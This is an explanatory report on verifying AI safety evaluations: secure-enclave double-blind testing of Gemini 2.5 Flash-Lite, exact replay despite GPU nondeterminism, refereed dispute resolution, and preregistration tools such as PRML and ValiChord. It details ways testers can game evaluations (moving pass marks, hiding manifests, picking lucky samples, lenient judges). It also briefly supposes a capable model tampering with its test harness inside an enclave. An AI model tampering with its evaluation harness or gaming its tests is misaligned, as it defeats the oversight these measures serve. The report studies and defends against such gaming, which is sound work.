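The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel processor that encrypts the machine's memory. According to MINT Research, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of it to June 17, 2025. The partners describe the model as "frontier-class", which seems generous for a budget model more than a year old. The test was still a realistic trial of the method, because Google sells access to the model and keeps its weights secret.

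AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that, according to MLCommons, normally uses more than 24,000 test prompts in twelve hazard categories. AVERI used a reserve set that no model had ever processed, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The paper doesn't include the number of prompts, and it lists the benchmark version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another, so readers can't tell exactly which test AVERI ran.

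AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff grade them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale measurements, and took no payment, MINT Research reports. Singapore's institute ran its own private prompts on the same model to look for content harmful in Singapore's context. The partners published no results from that test either.

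AVERI received the model's answer to every prompt, whereas an attestable audit would release only a single number. But AVERI's staff graded the answers after decrypting them, so the enclave's attestation could verify the run but not the grades.

AVERI's published test used only prompts and answers. Because the weights were inside the enclave, evaluators could in principle also have studied the model's internal calculations without receiving a copy of the weights. Some dangerous behaviour may be easier to find that way than from answers alone. Google would have had to approve the code and make sure that its output didn't reveal the weights.

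The paper puts the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article about the H100. The partners didn't report measuring the overhead in the pilot. If the figure holds for tests like this one, it is far below the fivefold overhead that Schnabl and colleagues hoped to reach with GPU enclaves. Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, though they don't say how long either took.

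### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

The paper admits that the pilot fell short of its design. Rewriting the Gemini software to use only public library functions proved too difficult, so some of Google's proprietary functions remained. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or restrict all of it to the permitted list. Google disclosed this to AVERI, which accepted it. This is the most serious gap, because the list was supposed to stop Google's code from leaking the prompts.

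AVERI also couldn't fully check the enclave's operating system, Google's Confidential Space. Its source code is public, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can reproduce it exactly to check that the enclave is running the public code.

Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. In the paper's general design, each participant verifies the report independently, so nobody has to rely on a central service. But in the pilot, AVERI had to rely partly on a service belonging to Google, whose model it was testing.

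These gaps are worse in combination. Google owned the model, the computer and the operating system, and it helped verify the evidence that all of them were working as promised. Google was both the cloud provider and the company being tested, which weakens the usual argument for trusting an enclave, that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer have little reason to collude against a customer.

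*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google could probably have seen them only by deliberately subverting the system. This is still much better than testing through an API, where the prompts pass through the developer's ordinary systems and could enter its training data by mistake. A government running secret cyberattack tests, one of the uses the paper proposes, might reasonably want stronger protection. It could ask to use another company's cloud, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's hardware with its weights.

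The paper's 30 co-authors all come from the five partners, and half list Google as an affiliation. Trask lists both Google and OpenMined, which develops the software the pilot promotes. The co-authors have an interest in presenting the pilot as a success, so their account of its faults is more believable, but the rest has no outside confirmation.

Larger models will be harder to test because they need many GPUs, and the connections between those GPUs need protection too. Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help with dangerous tests, since a model that tampered with its harness would change the enclave's hash and stop the run. This seems optimistic. They describe hashing the software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator could log in and change the code after the enclave had signed the hash. A capable model might be able to do the same.

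### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined had tried the basic procedure two years earlier with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a rehearsal in which public files stood in for the secrets:

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, in place of a secret Anthropic model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Test | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts, number unpublished |
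| Computer | Nvidia H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Nvidia H100 on Google's cloud |
| Who verified the attestation | Nvidia and Microsoft | Google |
| What the evaluator could see of the model | Its whole architecture | Some of the code, but not the weights |
| Who received the result | The researcher who started the test | AVERI, which then reported to Google |

The trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest, about 96% of the time, preparing and approving the code. Nobody needed to protect the five test items, so reaching agreement over real secrets would probably take far longer.

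One advantage of the 2024 trial over the later pilot was that the companies that verified the attestation were neither the developer nor the evaluator. A future test could use both independent verifiers and real secrets. According to the trial's report, the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster might also leak information about the model. This risk will matter more as evaluators move beyond a single chip.

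### What an outsider learned and what the partners could disclose

The pilot showed that a large developer was willing to run a commercial model on a test it couldn't read. That should make it harder for other developers to insist that evaluators hand over their prompts. But the partners published only the method, without even a verdict, so the public learned nothing about how safely Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite behaves. Outsiders can't check the run either, even though hardware secured much of the process.

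Withholding the score of a small pilot is defensible. Suppose a model gave unsafe answers to 3 of 100 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for its true rate of unsafe answers would run from about 1% to 8.5%, so reporting "97% safe" would suggest far more precision than the test had. With 30 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, the interval would narrow to between about 2.1% and 4.3%. Once evaluators use this method for full-sized tests, sample size will be a weak reason to withhold scores.

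The partners left out some facts that they could have published without endangering anyone's secrets, such as the number of prompts, the benchmark version, the model's settings and the instructions that AVERI's graders followed. For dangerous test sets, ISED recommends explaining how the evaluators created and validated the data, and possibly adding synthetic examples. The partners explained where the prompts came from and which hazards they covered, but a reader would also need the missing facts to interpret a score.

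AVERI could also publish a signed total, giving the number of prompts, the number of unsafe answers, and hashes of the model and the test set. Its signature would make AVERI answerable for the figure. For the enclave to sign the total instead, the grading would have to happen inside the enclave. This may be feasible, because MLCommons already uses a group of AI models to grade AILuminate answers. However, human graders could not then correct the AI graders' mistakes before the enclave signed the result.

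A score for each prompt would be more useful than a total. If AVERI listed each prompt's hazard category and grade, readers could see whether the three unsafe answers in the example were all about weapons. A reader who thought any unsafe answer about weapons should block a release could apply that rule without seeing the prompts. AVERI could also publish a hash of each prompt next to its score, which Every Eval Ever could accept for secret tests. The hash would stop AVERI from later swapping the prompt for an easier one.

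A plain hash would be risky, though, because a developer could guess a prompt, hash the guess and look for a match. To prevent this, AVERI could add a long random string to each prompt before hashing it and keep the string secret. The developer would then have to guess the string as well, which is practically impossible.

The random strings would also make delayed release possible. MLCommons built its reserve sets so that it could rotate prompts. When it retired a prompt, AVERI could publish it with its random string, the model's answer and the grade. Anyone could then check the prompt against the earlier hash and judge whether the grade was fair. Google might have replaced the model by then, but readers would learn how reliably AVERI grades and could better decide how much to trust its next report. AVERI could never safely release some of the prompts about weapons or cyberattacks, so this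 would work best for hazards such as hate speech.

An evaluator could also use the secret prompts to check whether a model had trained on the public ones. MLCommons has released 1,200 demonstration prompts. The evaluator could run these and a comparable secret set on the same model and grade both the same way. If the model did much better on the public prompts, contamination would be a likely explanation. ISED recommends using withheld items as this kind of control. Publishing the two scores would address the problem that double-blind testing is meant to solve, without exposing the secret prompts or the weights.

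The main obstacle to all these disclosures is getting the developer to agree. A developer that decides after the test will be tempted to approve only flattering results. Before the enclave runs, the parties already have to choose who receives the result, so they could also agree then on what to make public. A developer that hosted the enclave could still switch it off partway through, but without access to the answers, it couldn't tell which runs were going badly.

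## Replaying a test run and settling disputes over it

Replay means rerunning a recorded test on the same model and inputs to see whether the outputs match. Outsiders who do this don't have to trust the original tester or a chip manufacturer, but they need a copy of the model, which most leading developers keep secret. A proposal posted on the LessWrong forum in August 2026 would let outsiders later carry out checks that are currently impossible for them.

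### Hash, transcript and escrow

The proposal is about system cards, the documents in which developers report their safety tests when they release a model. Readers of a system card can't confirm that the tested model is the one they are using, or that a published transcript is complete. The proposal asks developers to do three things:

1. Publish a hash of each deployed version as part of the model's name.
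2. Run the system card's tests inside a secure enclave, which signs a complete transcript and hashes of the inputs.
3. Place an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow, for release on a schedule fixed in advance. For example, the release might come once public models already match it on every risk that the developer tracks.

| Measure | What an outsider can check while the weights are secret | What an outsider can check once they are public |
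|---|---|---|
| Hash | Whether the developer lists the same hash for the tested and deployed versions | Whether the released file has that hash |
| Signed transcript | Whether the answers deserved their scores, if the transcript is public | Whether the model gives those answers again |
| Escrow | Whether the escrow agent says it holds the right file | How the model behaves on any other test |

While the weights are secret, the hash does little to show which model is being served, because a developer could list the tested model's hash and serve a different model. The proposal suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to address this. The transcript also wouldn't prevent selective reporting, since it would cover only the run the developer chose to publish.

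Once the weights are public, anyone who saved a prompt, its settings and the answer could replay the prompt and find out whether the company had served the model it named. By then, people would already have relied on the safety tests for months or years, so the main benefit is deterrence. That depends on the weights being released, and a developer might object when the time came, citing safety or trade secrets. The proposal doesn't settle who would hold the file or who would decide that public models had caught up.

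A hash of the weights alone would stay the same if the company removed a safety filter, even though the answers customers get also depend on filters, hidden instructions and the software that runs the model. Hashing the whole system would detect the removal, but the hash would also change with every small update, and readers would struggle to tell which changes affected safety.

### Why the same model gives different answers

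Replay is a fair check only if an honest rerun gives the same answer. Language models often give different answers on a rerun, even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most likely next token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total.

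Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the other 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

A GPU normally adds numbers in the same order when it repeats exactly the same job. But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits the sums differently depending on the batch's size. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was. The numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

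Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked an open-weight Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

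Benchmark answers change too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on SGLang, a popular program for running language models, and the answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K (2.5%). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs also affect answers, especially for reasoning models, because a small early change can alter a long chain of thought.

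Differences between runs hardly matter to someone who only wants to check an average, since many of them will cancel out. They matter a lot in a dispute, because a tester who had changed 30 wrong answers to right ones could blame the mismatches on server load, and a challenger would have trouble proving otherwise. If replay were exact, one mismatch would show that something was wrong, and spot checks would be enough. A challenger who replayed 60 random answers from a long test would have about a 95% chance of catching a tester who had altered 5% of the test's answers. Someone would still have to investigate the mismatch, because an honest tester may have recorded the wrong software version.

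### The price of exact replay

Thinking Machines Lab's first version, in September 2025, took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang that was 34% slower on average. The mode also works at temperatures above zero, because each request can include a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

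The slowdown can be greater on a busy service. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request for deterministic output could cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%. By November 2026, Xin and colleagues had removed most of this slowdown. They kept the fast calculations and held constant only the few values through which the batch affects which calculation is used. On two models, each running on four GPUs, their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, while the existing deterministic modes took up to 10.3 times as long. A developer could easily accept the smaller slowdown for a safety test, but would have to publish the values with the transcript, because different values can give different answers.

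A "deterministic" setting doesn't always deliver exact replay, though. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM by comparing the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed at least some comparisons of every kind, such as those in which the software read the same prompt in pieces of different sizes. The paper's own system passed all 5,488 of its comparisons, and the paper includes a computer-checked proof that the system's scheduling can't affect the results. Small differences in the raw scores often leave the text unchanged, so the SGLang and vLLM modes may be good enough for comparing answers, but they aren't good enough for comparing hashes of the model's internal calculations.

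Outsiders also rarely own the same hardware as the developer. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes getting the same result twice on one machine from getting it on different machines. The latter is harder because each type of chip splits up sums in its own way. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* adds that results can change with the number of GPUs that share a model.

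*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that gave identical results on three generations of GPU for a model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents simulators of GPU arithmetic that matched the real chips on all 100,000 random matrix multiplications tested.

Donaghy and colleagues, who work for the company Gensyn, have applied exact replay to a whole training run. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters and published its data, its code and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes. Replaying the entire run on one machine isn't feasible, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. The training cost about five times as much as it would have with optimised software. Partly for that reason, they used far less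 data than the developers of a comparable open model, and theirs does worse on benchmarks.

### Finding the one step in dispute

Suppose a tester publishes an answer and a challenger who replays the prompt gets a different one. A referee could rerun the whole computation, but would need as much computing power as the tester. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), also from Gensyn, adapts a less compute-intensive method from 2013 called refereed delegation. If two computations start from the same state and end in different states, they must first diverge at some step, and the referee only has to find that step and repeat it.

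The original method finds it by halving. Take a computation with 1,048,576 steps, in which each party has committed to a hash of the computer's state after every step. The parties agree at the start and disagree at the end. If they first diverge at step 700,000, the search begins like this:

1. The referee compares the hashes for step 524,288. They match, so the parties diverged later.
2. The hashes for step 786,432 differ, so the parties diverged somewhere between those two steps.
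3. The hashes for step 655,360 match, which leaves 131,072 steps.

Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds reduce 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps to one. The referee starts from the last state that both parties accept, carries out that step and checks whose hash is right. The referee therefore repeats about one millionth of the computation.

Verde uses fewer rounds because hashes are short enough for each party to send dozens at once, which is quicker than 20 exchanges. If each round divided the range into 32 parts, the same search would take four rounds, because 32⁴ is also 1,048,576.

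Hashing a large model after every training step would be slow, since each hash takes about 15 seconds for Llama-8B. The parties therefore save only occasional checkpoints. When a dispute arises, they rerun the training between the last checkpoint that matches and the first that doesn't, saving more checkpoints along the way, and then repeat the process on the shorter stretch where the new checkpoints first differ. With 20 checkpoints per round, they rerun less than 6% of the training in total.

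Once the referee knows the training step, the parties compare the individual operations within it, such as a single matrix multiplication. For the first operation on which they differ, each party hands over a record of what the operation was, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. What the referee does next depends on the difference:

- If the parties recorded different operations, the referee checks which one belongs to the agreed model.
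- If the inputs differ, the referee traces them back to the agreed starting point or to an earlier operation on which both parties agree.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats the operation or splits it into smaller ones.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes the referee about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. They mostly describe training, but the method also works for a model's answers. In a benchmark, the parties could go straight to a question where their results differ, then to the first token that differs, and then to the operation that caused the difference.

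The method guarantees the right result if at least one party is honest. If both cheat in different ways, the referee will expose one and accept the other's wrong result. If they agree on a false result, there is no dispute to settle. For AI evaluations, the bigger obstacle is that the challenger needs the weights. Anyone can challenge a result for an open-weight model, but only an auditor or escrow agent with a copy could challenge one for a secret model.

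### What Verde and Judge can deliver

Refereed delegation needs exact reproducibility, because otherwise two honest parties would accuse each other. Verde relies on RepOps, Gensyn's library of operations that add numbers in the same order on every supported GPU. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer models took with RepOps than with the standard PyTorch software:

| Model | GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
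|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

An answer from Llama-8B therefore takes about twice as long as usual. Two parties each have to produce it, so the total computing time is about four times that of an ordinary run. Zero-knowledge proofs don't need a second party with the weights, but they still had overheads of more than 40 times in late 2026.

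The overhead for a modern commercial model is probably higher than the table suggests. Verde's tests used 32-bit numbers on one GPU, while companies usually run large models with fewer bits per number on several GPUs. In a short benchmark that Gensyn ran with a 16-bit version of its own model on eight GPUs, training with RepOps was 12.2 times slower than with optimised PyTorch. For large matrix multiplications, the Verde paper's introduction puts the overhead below 30%, but its benchmarks show about 35% on one GPU and 60% to 70% on another.

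Gensyn has used Verde in an AI grader called Judge. *Introducing Judge* points out that most AI graders run behind a company's API, and the company may update them without notice. Judge runs on reproducible software, and Verde settles any disagreement about what Judge decided. Judge was first used in a betting game in which AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as clues appeared one by one. Early correct bets paid more, and Judge decided which answer was right.

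This solves the problem that nobody can rerun a grade from a model its owner has replaced. But a reproducible grader can still grade badly. If Judge gave higher grades to apologetic or wordy answers, as some AI safety judges do, every computer that ran it correctly would reproduce the same biased grade, and Verde would confirm it. A fixed public grader may also be easier to exploit, because a developer can privately test answers on it until one gets a high grade.

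Gensyn acknowledges this kind of limit in another product, which produces a receipt linking a model, a prompt, the settings and an answer. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, says that a receipt "is not a lie detector" and can't show whether a benchmark was well designed. It also says that validating a receipt shows that nobody has tampered with it, but only rerunning the job gives good evidence that the answer came from the model.

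### Disputes that recomputation can't settle

Recomputation can settle whether somebody carried out an agreed calculation correctly. Many disputes about evaluations are about something else:

| Question in dispute | Can recomputation settle it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Did this model give this answer? | Yes, if both sides have the model and settings | |
| Did the scoring code give this mark? | Yes | |
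| Did the AI grader give this mark? | Yes, if the grader is fixed and available | |
| Was the grader's mark right? | No | Experts who regrade a sample |
| Were the test items fair? | No | Review of the items, as with the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro |
| Did the tester hide other runs? | No | A public entry before each run |
| Was the pass mark high enough? | No | Argument about the harm in question; fixing the mark in advance shows only that nobody moved it |

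Tests of AI agents can be only partly replayed. An agent may search the web or attack a simulated network, and those systems may respond differently next time. A challenger can feed the recorded responses back to the model and check that it takes the same actions, but has to trust that the tester recorded them accurately.

Another approach is to have people with money at stake rule on such questions. In *Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025), whoever performs a task posts a bond. Anyone may challenge the result by posting their own bond, and verifiers then decide who is right. If the challenge succeeds, the performer loses money and the challenger earns a reward. Others can challenge the verifiers' ruling in the same way. Shi and Joo list model evaluation as one possible use.

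The bond must be larger than the cost of checking a result divided by the probability that the result is wrong. If a check costs $500 and the probability of an error is 5%, the bond must exceed $10,000. With a smaller bond, challengers would lose money on average and might not bother to check.

The scheme assumes that somebody can detect and demonstrate any error at a limited cost. That is reasonable for an error in adding up a score, but much less so for a claim that a model should refuse 90% of harmful requests instead of 80%, because no demonstration would force an honest opponent to agree. The verifiers would in effect be voting on policy, and a wealthy developer could keep challenging their rulings after its critics had run out of money.

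### Transcripts and weights too dangerous to publish

The public would most like to check the tests for dangerous capabilities, but their transcripts are the riskiest to publish. A test of knowledge about biological weapons may produce usable instructions. A test of safeguards may reveal a jailbreak that still works on the public service. Deterministic inference would make such a jailbreak more reliable, because the same prompt and settings would give the same answer.

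A developer could release only the harmless parts of a transcript, with a hash of the full transcript so that a government or an auditor could confirm it had received the original. The public could then recompute only part of the score. Weapons instructions would still be dangerous even if the developer released the weights years later, so some transcripts should probably stay private permanently.

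Releasing the weights is an even bigger step because nobody can take them back. People who download a model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and competitors can study its design. The proposal limits the extra harm by delaying release until public models are equally dangerous. But the delay addresses only the risks the developer tracks, and tests with small computing budgets can greatly understate what a model can do. Someone might also discover a dangerous use that no test covered.

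The condition would probably take longest to meet for the most capable models, so outsiders would wait longest to check the most important safety tests. In the meantime, the escrow agent could let several independent teams replay random parts of the private transcript without copying the weights. If a team's result differed from the developer's, a referee could find the disputed operation and repeat it. The public would need to trust only that at least one of the teams was honest and free to publish its objection.

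## PRML and fixing pass criteria before a test

Replaying a test can confirm that a model refused 470 of 500 harmful prompts, but it can't show whether the developer chose the pass mark before or after seeing that number. A developer who had planned to require 95% could lower the mark to 93% after seeing the model score 94%, then report a pass. Developers can also choose the metric or dataset after seeing the results, for example by measuring four things and reporting the best one. Reports usually list these choices beside the result, so readers can't tell which came first.

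Medical researchers deal with this problem by preregistration, which means filing a plan before they know the results. Several groups want AI evaluators to do the same. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, asks evaluators to submit their plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data, and to explain any departures from it in the final report. *Evaluation Cards*, by Reuel and colleagues, asks that the plan cover thresholds, decision rules and permitted deviations, and record how well the evaluators expect the system to do. The plan field in *Evaluation Cards* is empty, which suggests that hardly anyone does this yet.

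PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is a small open specification from 2026 that lets a computer check whether the criteria in a report match the ones the developer recorded earlier. Its author, Cüneyt Öztürk, has also written free software for it called falsify.

### Nine fields and a timestamp

A developer who uses PRML writes a short file, the manifest, before the test. It has nine required fields, filled in here for a refusal test:

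| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Format version | prml/0.1 |
| Claim identifier | A unique code |
| Creation time | May 1, 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| Metric | Refusal rate |
| Comparator | At least |
| Threshold | 0.95 |
| Dataset | A name and the hash of the file of 500 prompts |
| Seed | 42 |
| Producer | The developer's name |

The software rewrites the manifest in a standard form before hashing it, because a single extra space changes the hash. In *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, Öztürk describes how three programming languages wrote 0.000001 in three ways, which gave the same manifest three different hashes. The specification now prescribes how to write such numbers.

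An independent timestamp authority then signs the hash together with the time. The developer can also enter the hash in Rekor, a public transparency log. After the test, anyone with the manifest can recompute its hash offline and compare it with the recorded one. In the example in falsify's documentation, the timestamp authority and the log both belong to Sigstore, an open-source project, so both records of the date come from the same organisation.

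The refusal test requires the model to refuse 95% of 500 prompts, or 475. The model refuses 470, so the software reports FAIL. If the developer lowers the threshold in the manifest to 0.93, the hash no longer matches and the software reports TAMPERED. It reports this even when the change doesn't affect the outcome. In falsify's own example, a score of 0.934 would pass at both the original threshold of 0.85 and the altered one of 0.80, but the altered manifest still fails the check.

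A matching hash doesn't prove that the dataset was sensible, or even that it existed. The dataset hash in Öztürk's published sample manifest is the hash of an empty file. That is harmless in a sample, but a reader without the dataset couldn't spot the same thing in a real manifest.

### How a developer could still cheat

A developer could prepare five manifests, with thresholds of 91%, 92%, 93%, 94% and 95%, and timestamp them all before the test. If the model then scored 94%, the developer could publish the 94% manifest, which would pass every check, and never mention the 95% one. PRML makes this easy to hide because its sealed option publishes only the hash and the timestamp. falsify-inspect's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, the documentation for an add-on to AISI's testing software, says that PRML doesn't commit anyone to publishing every claim they register.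 Companies selected their best variants on Chatbot Arena in much the same way.

Öztürk suggests that an outside registrar number each developer's claims in order, so that readers would notice if claim 4 appeared without claims 1, 2, 3 and 5. *Sealed predictions a solution* describes another possibility, an app that automatically opens a sealed claim on a date chosen in advance and doesn't let its author delete it. All five manifests would then become public. Either remedy would fail if the developer could register under five names.

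The developer could also run the test first and write the manifest afterwards. The timestamp shows that the manifest existed by a certain time, but not that the test happened later. Suppose a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in general. On a random sample of 500, it has about a 20% chance of reaching 475 refusals. If the developer privately tries five samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 67%. The developer can then write a manifest with the hash of the lucky sample, have it timestamped, and announce a pass.

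To prevent this, the developer could commit to a pool of 10,000 prompts and use a public random number, released after the timestamp, to select the 500. This would stop the developer from choosing a favourable sample, but they could still set the pass mark after a private trial run. In an August fundraising page on Manifund, a website where donors back projects, Öztürk called linking a manifest to evidence from the run the main remaining technical gap. By November, falsify had commands for this, but according to its documentation, a receipt still didn't show that the run came after the timestamp.

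Misreporting the count is even easier. In falsify's basic check, the user types in the observed score, so a developer who types 0.95 instead of 0.94 gets a PASS. The Inspect add-on reads the score from the test log, but the developer controls the log. Readers would need the item scores, a witness or a replay to detect the false score.

The nine fields also leave out two important details, which model the developer tested and how the grader decides what counts as a refusal. The Inspect add-on records the model version. But "refusal rate" is only a name, so a developer could switch to a more lenient AI judge without changing the manifest. If the new judge counted five half-hearted answers as refusals, the score would rise from 470 to 475 and the model would pass with the same hash. A developer should therefore commit to the judge's version and instructions as well.

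Ordinary preregistration handles this better, because a written plan can include the grading instructions. *PREP-Eval* also expects evaluators to adjust their plans after pilot tests and document the changes, whereas PRML treats any edit to a manifest as tampering. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, registered its plan on the Open Science Framework, a research repository, and lists its deviations. It says that the plan was timestamped before the manuscript was posted, but that alone doesn't show that the plan came before the data. Readers would probably learn more about a single important safety test from a full plan of this kind than from a PRML manifest, but PRML is better suited to checking thousands of routine claims automatically.

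### PRML's adoption so far

On May 8, 2026, Öztürk used PRML to commit publicly to a target for PRML itself, predicting at least three independent contributors to the next version within two weeks. Writing as sk8ordie84 in *Lock #2* (2026), he reported that there had been none. Two days before the deadline, he also found that PRML's registry showed eight organisations or people as producers of manifests when there were only two. He published both facts, to the project's credit, but they show how few people were using PRML.

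By mid-November, falsify had reached version 0.7.1, with matching implementations in Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust. The documentation calls these independent but says elsewhere that no independent implementation exists yet. Öztürk wrote all four, with heavy use of AI coding assistants. In September, also on Manifund, he asked for $6,000 to pay an outsider to try to break the system. He worried that it might survive the review and he would still be the only person using PRML.

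PRML appears in several catalogues, including AISI's list of Inspect extensions and an OECD list of AI tools, to which Öztürk submitted it. The documentation says these listings aren't adoption. A more useful demonstration is a test of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text. Öztürk's project timestamped six pass marks on October 11, before the main run. It then published every output and reported that eight of twelve outcomes met the pass marks. Outsiders can recompute those scores from the outputs, which they couldn't do from a manifest alone.

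The project has set February 1, 2027, as the deadline for showing that somebody else wants it. It will go into maintenance mode unless one of these happens by then:

- an organisation requires a PRML receipt before it will accept an evaluation
- a customer pays for work that uses PRML
- another testing framework builds PRML in as an option

This is a low bar, since one small contract would clear it. The original deadline was December 1, 2026, and the original criterion was adoption by another framework. Öztürk announced on August 29 that both had changed and said pending funding decisions had affected the date. The later date and broader criterion make the test easier to pass, but readers know about the changes only because he disclosed them. At the time, the project had received no outside funding and had no paying customers.

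Öztürk also examined 29 case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. He found only three from which readers could work out the rule separating a good result from a bad one, and only one that gave an explicit numerical threshold. He has an interest in finding such gaps, but he published his judgement on each document so that others can dispute it. If his count is right, most of these reports need a published pass mark before a timestamp would be useful.

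Öztürk thinks the best objection to PRML came from an assurance firm, which told him that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. A client who has signed such a plan doesn't need a hash to know what it said. An outsider who receives only the verdict still has to trust the firm, but the firm could solve this by publishing the plan, or a timestamped hash of it, before the test.

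### ValiChord's sealed verdicts

A manifest prevents the developer from quietly changing the criteria, but it doesn't make the validators who check the result independent of each other. If one validator publishes a verdict first, others may copy it to save effort or avoid an argument. Learn Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes this problem on Bittensor, a blockchain network where validators score other participants' work. The network hides the scores until it is too late to copy them.

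ValiChord applies the same idea to AI evaluations. *Distributed Validation Infrastructure* describes its earlier purpose, checking whether scientific findings can be reproduced. Under the current plan, several validators each try to reproduce a published result and record a commitment to their verdict. Once all the commitments are in, the validators reveal their verdicts, and the system rejects any that doesn't match its commitment. The public record keeps both agreements and disagreements.

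Suppose three validators rerun the refusal test, and two confirm the developer's score while one doesn't. If each committed to a verdict before seeing the others', none can change it afterwards or claim to have reached a different one. Each commitment would need to include a random string, as hashes of secret prompts do, because a verdict with two possible values is easy to guess. The last validator to reveal could still refuse, though the missing verdict would be visible. To judge who was right, readers would also need the validators' outputs and scores.

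Ceri John, a music teacher and documentary filmmaker in the UK, built ValiChord alone. John reports having a network of five computers, connections to several testing tools, including Inspect, and a demonstration that runs the whole procedure in about 90 seconds. These show that the software works. John is seeking up to $63,000 for the more important steps, which are still only planned: a security audit, at least 50 records of AI validators checking real published claims, and the first computers run by anyone else. John says that nobody, including John, can edit a record afterwards, but this is hard to rely on while John operates the whole network.

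For now the validators are AI agents, which makes their independence doubtful. If each of three validators wrongly confirms a false result 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will do so once in 1,000 cases. If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, all three could be wrong nearly once in ten. Sealing their verdicts prevents copying but can't correct mistakes they share. John acknowledges this risk and says the project is most likely to fail because no evaluation organisation or journal adopts it.

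### Who would ask for signed claims

PRML and ValiChord both need users more than new features. Demand for signed claims could come from regulators, organisations that buy AI systems, insurers, consumers, or developers who want to prove that an answer came from their model and not a cheaper copy trained on its outputs.

Organisations that buy AI seem the most promising, because they can write the requirement into a contract. A hospital could refuse to accept a system unless both sides had signed the pass criteria before testing. This would also solve the problem of the five hidden manifests, since the hospital would know which one it had signed. Falsify's documentation offers a template contract clause for buyers and a paid service in which both sides sign the plan. An insurer could set a similar condition before covering losses caused by a model.

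Regulators could create much more demand, but they may not need PRML. Illinois will make large developers publish their risk frameworks, and anyone who saves a dated copy can later show that a threshold has changed. A hash would help mainly with criteria that developers have to keep secret, such as the pass mark for a confidential weapons test.

Consumers will probably keep choosing AI products on price and quality. Developers worried about copying have a commercial reason to sign their models' outputs, but those signatures would not show whether a model had passed a test.

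Signatures cost almost nothing, but the work behind them can be expensive. If three specialists each spend five minutes grading every answer in a 500-question medical test, the grading takes 125 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $18,750 for one version of one model. Small developers would find this harder to afford than large ones. If buyers rewarded developers for the number of signed claims, a developer could also collect dozens of signatures on easy tests.

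### Combining signatures and spotting fake ones

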